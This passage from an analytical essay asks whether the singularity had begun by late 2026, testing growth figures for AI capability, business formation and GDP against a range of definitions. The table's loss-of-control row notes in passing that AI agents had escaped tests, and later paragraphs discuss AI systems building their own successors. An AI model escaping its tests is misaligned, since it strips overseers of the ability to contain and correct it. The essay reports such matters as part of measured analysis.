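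A steady gain in points is compatible with exponential growth in something else. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, which would make 16 points a year equivalent to a twelvefold gain in efficiency every year. But the yearly gain in points was barely rising, which is evidence against the idea that growth in 2026 was on course to reach infinity soon.

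The intervals between new models did not keep shrinking at their early rate. Shivam cites release dates compiled by Forbes, according to which Anthropic took 444 days between two of its leading models, then 186, then 73. Each interval was about 40 per cent as long as the one before, and a series that keeps shrinking like that reaches zero within a finite time. At that rate, the next interval would have been 29 days, but the average in 2026 was about 60. The intervals are a poor measure of progress in any case, because companies also decide for commercial reasons when to release a model and what to call it.

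The best example of change too fast for people to keep up with came from mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems, according to Kahn. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #189* that they include solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, at an average of about three hours of computing each. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

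How much progress this represents depends on what counts as progress in mathematics. If mathematicians had been solving three of the 500 problems a year, 90 solutions would be thirty years of work done in a day, provided they hold up. Progress measured by what people understand will take longer, because a computer's check shows only that a theorem is true, and mathematicians also want to know why. Kahn reports that working through the proofs will take months, perhaps years. Clark thinks people may spend tens or hundreds of times as long understanding such results as the machines spent producing them. If the machines spent three hours on a solution and understanding it takes a hundred times as long, a mathematician would need about eight weeks of full-time work for each one.

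Stripe told Fortune that incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up companies, had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year, its largest increase ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage. If revenue grows in a straight line, the median 2026 business needs eight months to reach the monthly income that its 2025 counterpart reached in twelve.

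That is an acceleration, but a factor of 1.5 is well below the factors of four or more that most timescale definitions require. It may also partly reflect a change in Stripe's mix of customers. AI companies tend to grow quickly and take payments online, so a larger share of them among new customers would raise the median even if other businesses grew no faster than before. An analysis of Census Bureau data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which Kahn also cites, found a 20 per cent rise in one-person firms since 2025 but almost no change in the formation of larger ones. The institute credits AI tools that let one person do the work of several. But some of these founders may have started working for themselves because they lost their jobs, which would not be a sign of faster progress.

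Most established firms changed more slowly. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of US firms reporting AI use in the Census Bureau's survey had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Half of all firms would be using AI in nearly five years if the share kept rising by six percentage points a year, or in a little under three if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Even these figures may overstate how much work has changed, because the survey counts firms whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot for help the same as firms that have rebuilt their business around AI.

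Growth in world output did not accelerate. Khaleej Times' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026) reports that in October the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, credited AI investment with keeping growth at around 3 per cent despite a shock to energy supplies. This effect came from building data centres, and a boom in railways or housing could have done the same. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* explains that Kurzweil's account implies a stronger effect, in which income growth itself speeds up as the singularity approaches.

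### A $44 trillion economy

Clark's lecture also contained a scenario that anyone will be able to check against the national accounts. Anthropic's model has US gross domestic product (GDP) reaching $44 trillion by 2030, provided that AI systems can do a broad range of tasks on their own and spread quickly through the economy. Asianet Newsable (2026) calls this an extreme scenario and gives the starting figure as $30.77 trillion. If the rise takes four years, the annual growth rate is

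(44 / 30.77)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 9.4 per cent

and output doubles in just under eight years.

The scenario's growth rate is far below the 30 per cent a year that economists call explosive. At 30 per cent, GDP would reach about $88 trillion in four years, twice the figure in the scenario. China's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades, and few people called that a singularity, though China could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere, while the United States would have to invent much of what it needed. Clark also says that such growth would require new industries and inventions.

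The scenario looks much larger over a human generation of 25 years. Annual growth of 9.4 per cent would multiply output more than ninefold in that time, while 2 per cent, a typical rate for the United States after inflation, would raise it by 64 per cent. At the faster rate, a century of growth at 2 per cent would take 22 years.

That result depends on whether the $44 trillion allows for inflation, which Clark does not specify. If it doesn't, and prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, real growth is about 6.7 per cent a year and a century's growth takes 31 years, longer than a generation. If $30.77 trillion was the total for 2025, so that the rise takes five years, growth before adjusting for inflation is only 7.4 per cent a year. The lecture's most ambitious scenario is therefore close to one timescale threshold and far from another. Because it describes 2030, it is not evidence that the singularity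 had begun by the end of 2026.

The next table puts the scenario beside the other growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 4 minutes to 12 hours in about two years | 3 months |
| New sign-ups to Stripe | 50% in a year | 1.7 years |
| Share of US firms that use AI | 18% to 22% in eight months | 2.3 years |
| US GDP in Clark's scenario | 43% in four years | 7.8 years |
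| World output | 3% a year | 23 years |

With a human reference time of one year, METR's horizon crossed the threshold well before 2026, because it doubled about every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025. World output was nowhere near doubling within a year. If the reference time were a 25-year generation, ordinary output growth of 3 per cent would count as a singularity, and by Hanson's figures the world economy was growing faster than that in 2008.

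### Each definition applied

| Definition | What would count as evidence | What people knew in late 2026 | Had it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important change within a lifetime | Adults live in conditions their schooling did not prepare them for | Whitehead thought this was already true in 1931 | Yes, long before AI |
| A new technology overtakes an old one | AI does most of the work in some trade | Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adopts | Yes, in parts of programming |
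| A century of progress in a decade | Progress across many fields at ten times the normal pace | A burst in mathematics, but no measured tenfold speed-up across science | Not shown |
| Explosive economic growth | World output grows by 30% a year | About 3% | No |
| Growth toward infinity at a finite date | Growth rates that keep rising as the quantity grows | Epoch's index rose steadily, and world growth did not accelerate | No sign of it |
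| A limit on prediction | Forecasts in many fields stop beating simple extrapolation | Nobody had shown this, and ordinary economic forecasts still worked | Not shown |
| Self-sustaining intelligence explosion | AI progress keeps accelerating with fixed numbers of researchers and computers | Rough estimates put the feedback below the level required | Probably not |
| Superintelligence | AI far surpasses the best people in nearly every field | Great strength in mathematics, weakness in driving and visual reasoning | No |
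| Merger of people and AI | Brain implants make people much more intelligent | No such implants | No |
| Loss of control | People can no longer stop or correct AI systems | Agents had escaped tests, but companies could still halt them | Not shown |

The "yes" answers come from the definitions that are easiest to meet. This doesn't make those definitions wrong, but few people would be surprised to learn that some technology had overtaken another. The declarations in the first table seem to be about a larger change than that.

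Of the answers near "no", the one on self-improvement is the least certain. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. By October, Clark thought this was more likely to happen in 2027. One reason was a test called TasteVal, in which AI systems design experiments and interpret the results. The best model needed less than half as much computing power as 24 experienced researchers to do equally well, and the skill of such models had been doubling about every three months. But the test has only eight tasks, and the margin of error for the model's advantage over the researchers runs from almost none to more than fourfold. The people who ran the test also chose the problems for the AI systems, and choosing problems may be the hardest part of research.

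Clark's two forecasts show that he does not regard full recursive self-improvement as necessary for the singularity, because in October he believed that the singularity was here and that full recursive self-improvement was not. Russell seems to regard it as necessary. The two could therefore agree entirely about what the same research systems can do and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

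### Same facts, opposite answers

A doctoral student in mathematics and a hospital manager could accept every figure above and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. The student is two years into a four-year project on an open problem, and in October a machine's solution was published. He thinks the singularity has begun. The manager is planning a new wing that will take ten years to build. Her staff use AI to write up their notes, but the hospital has the same number of beds and the same waiting list as last year, and she thinks the idea is silly. Each is judging the pace of change in their own field against the length of their own project, which is a doctorate for him and a building for her.

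Much of the public argument has this form, but not all of it. To find out whether a disagreement is only about the word "singularity", we can ask both people to predict something without using it. If the student and the manager expect the same US GDP in 2030 and the same waiting list in her hospital, they disagree only about what to call it. Marcus and Clark disagree about more than the word. Marcus thinks it most likely that nobody will build superintelligence this decade, while Clark expects AI that can build its own successor within a year or two.

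The disagreement between Altman and Russell is harder to classify. If Russell reads him correctly, both thought in July that AI would not do a large part of OpenAI's research until 2028, and they differed only over whether to call the stage before that the singularity. But Altman also thinks superintelligence is close and will be "hugely positive" for the world, and Russell might well dispute that whatever terms they used.

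Measurements made in 2026 could not show whether the singularity had begun, because that can depend on what happens afterwards. Economists usually date the start of a recession months later, since two bad months may be followed by a recovery. Similarly, if AI systems take over most AI research in 2028 and medicine and energy then advance ten times as fast as before, historians may reasonably date the singularity from 2026, and Clark will have been right. If progress instead levels off in 2027, the same test scores and manuscripts will mark the steep part of an S-curve.
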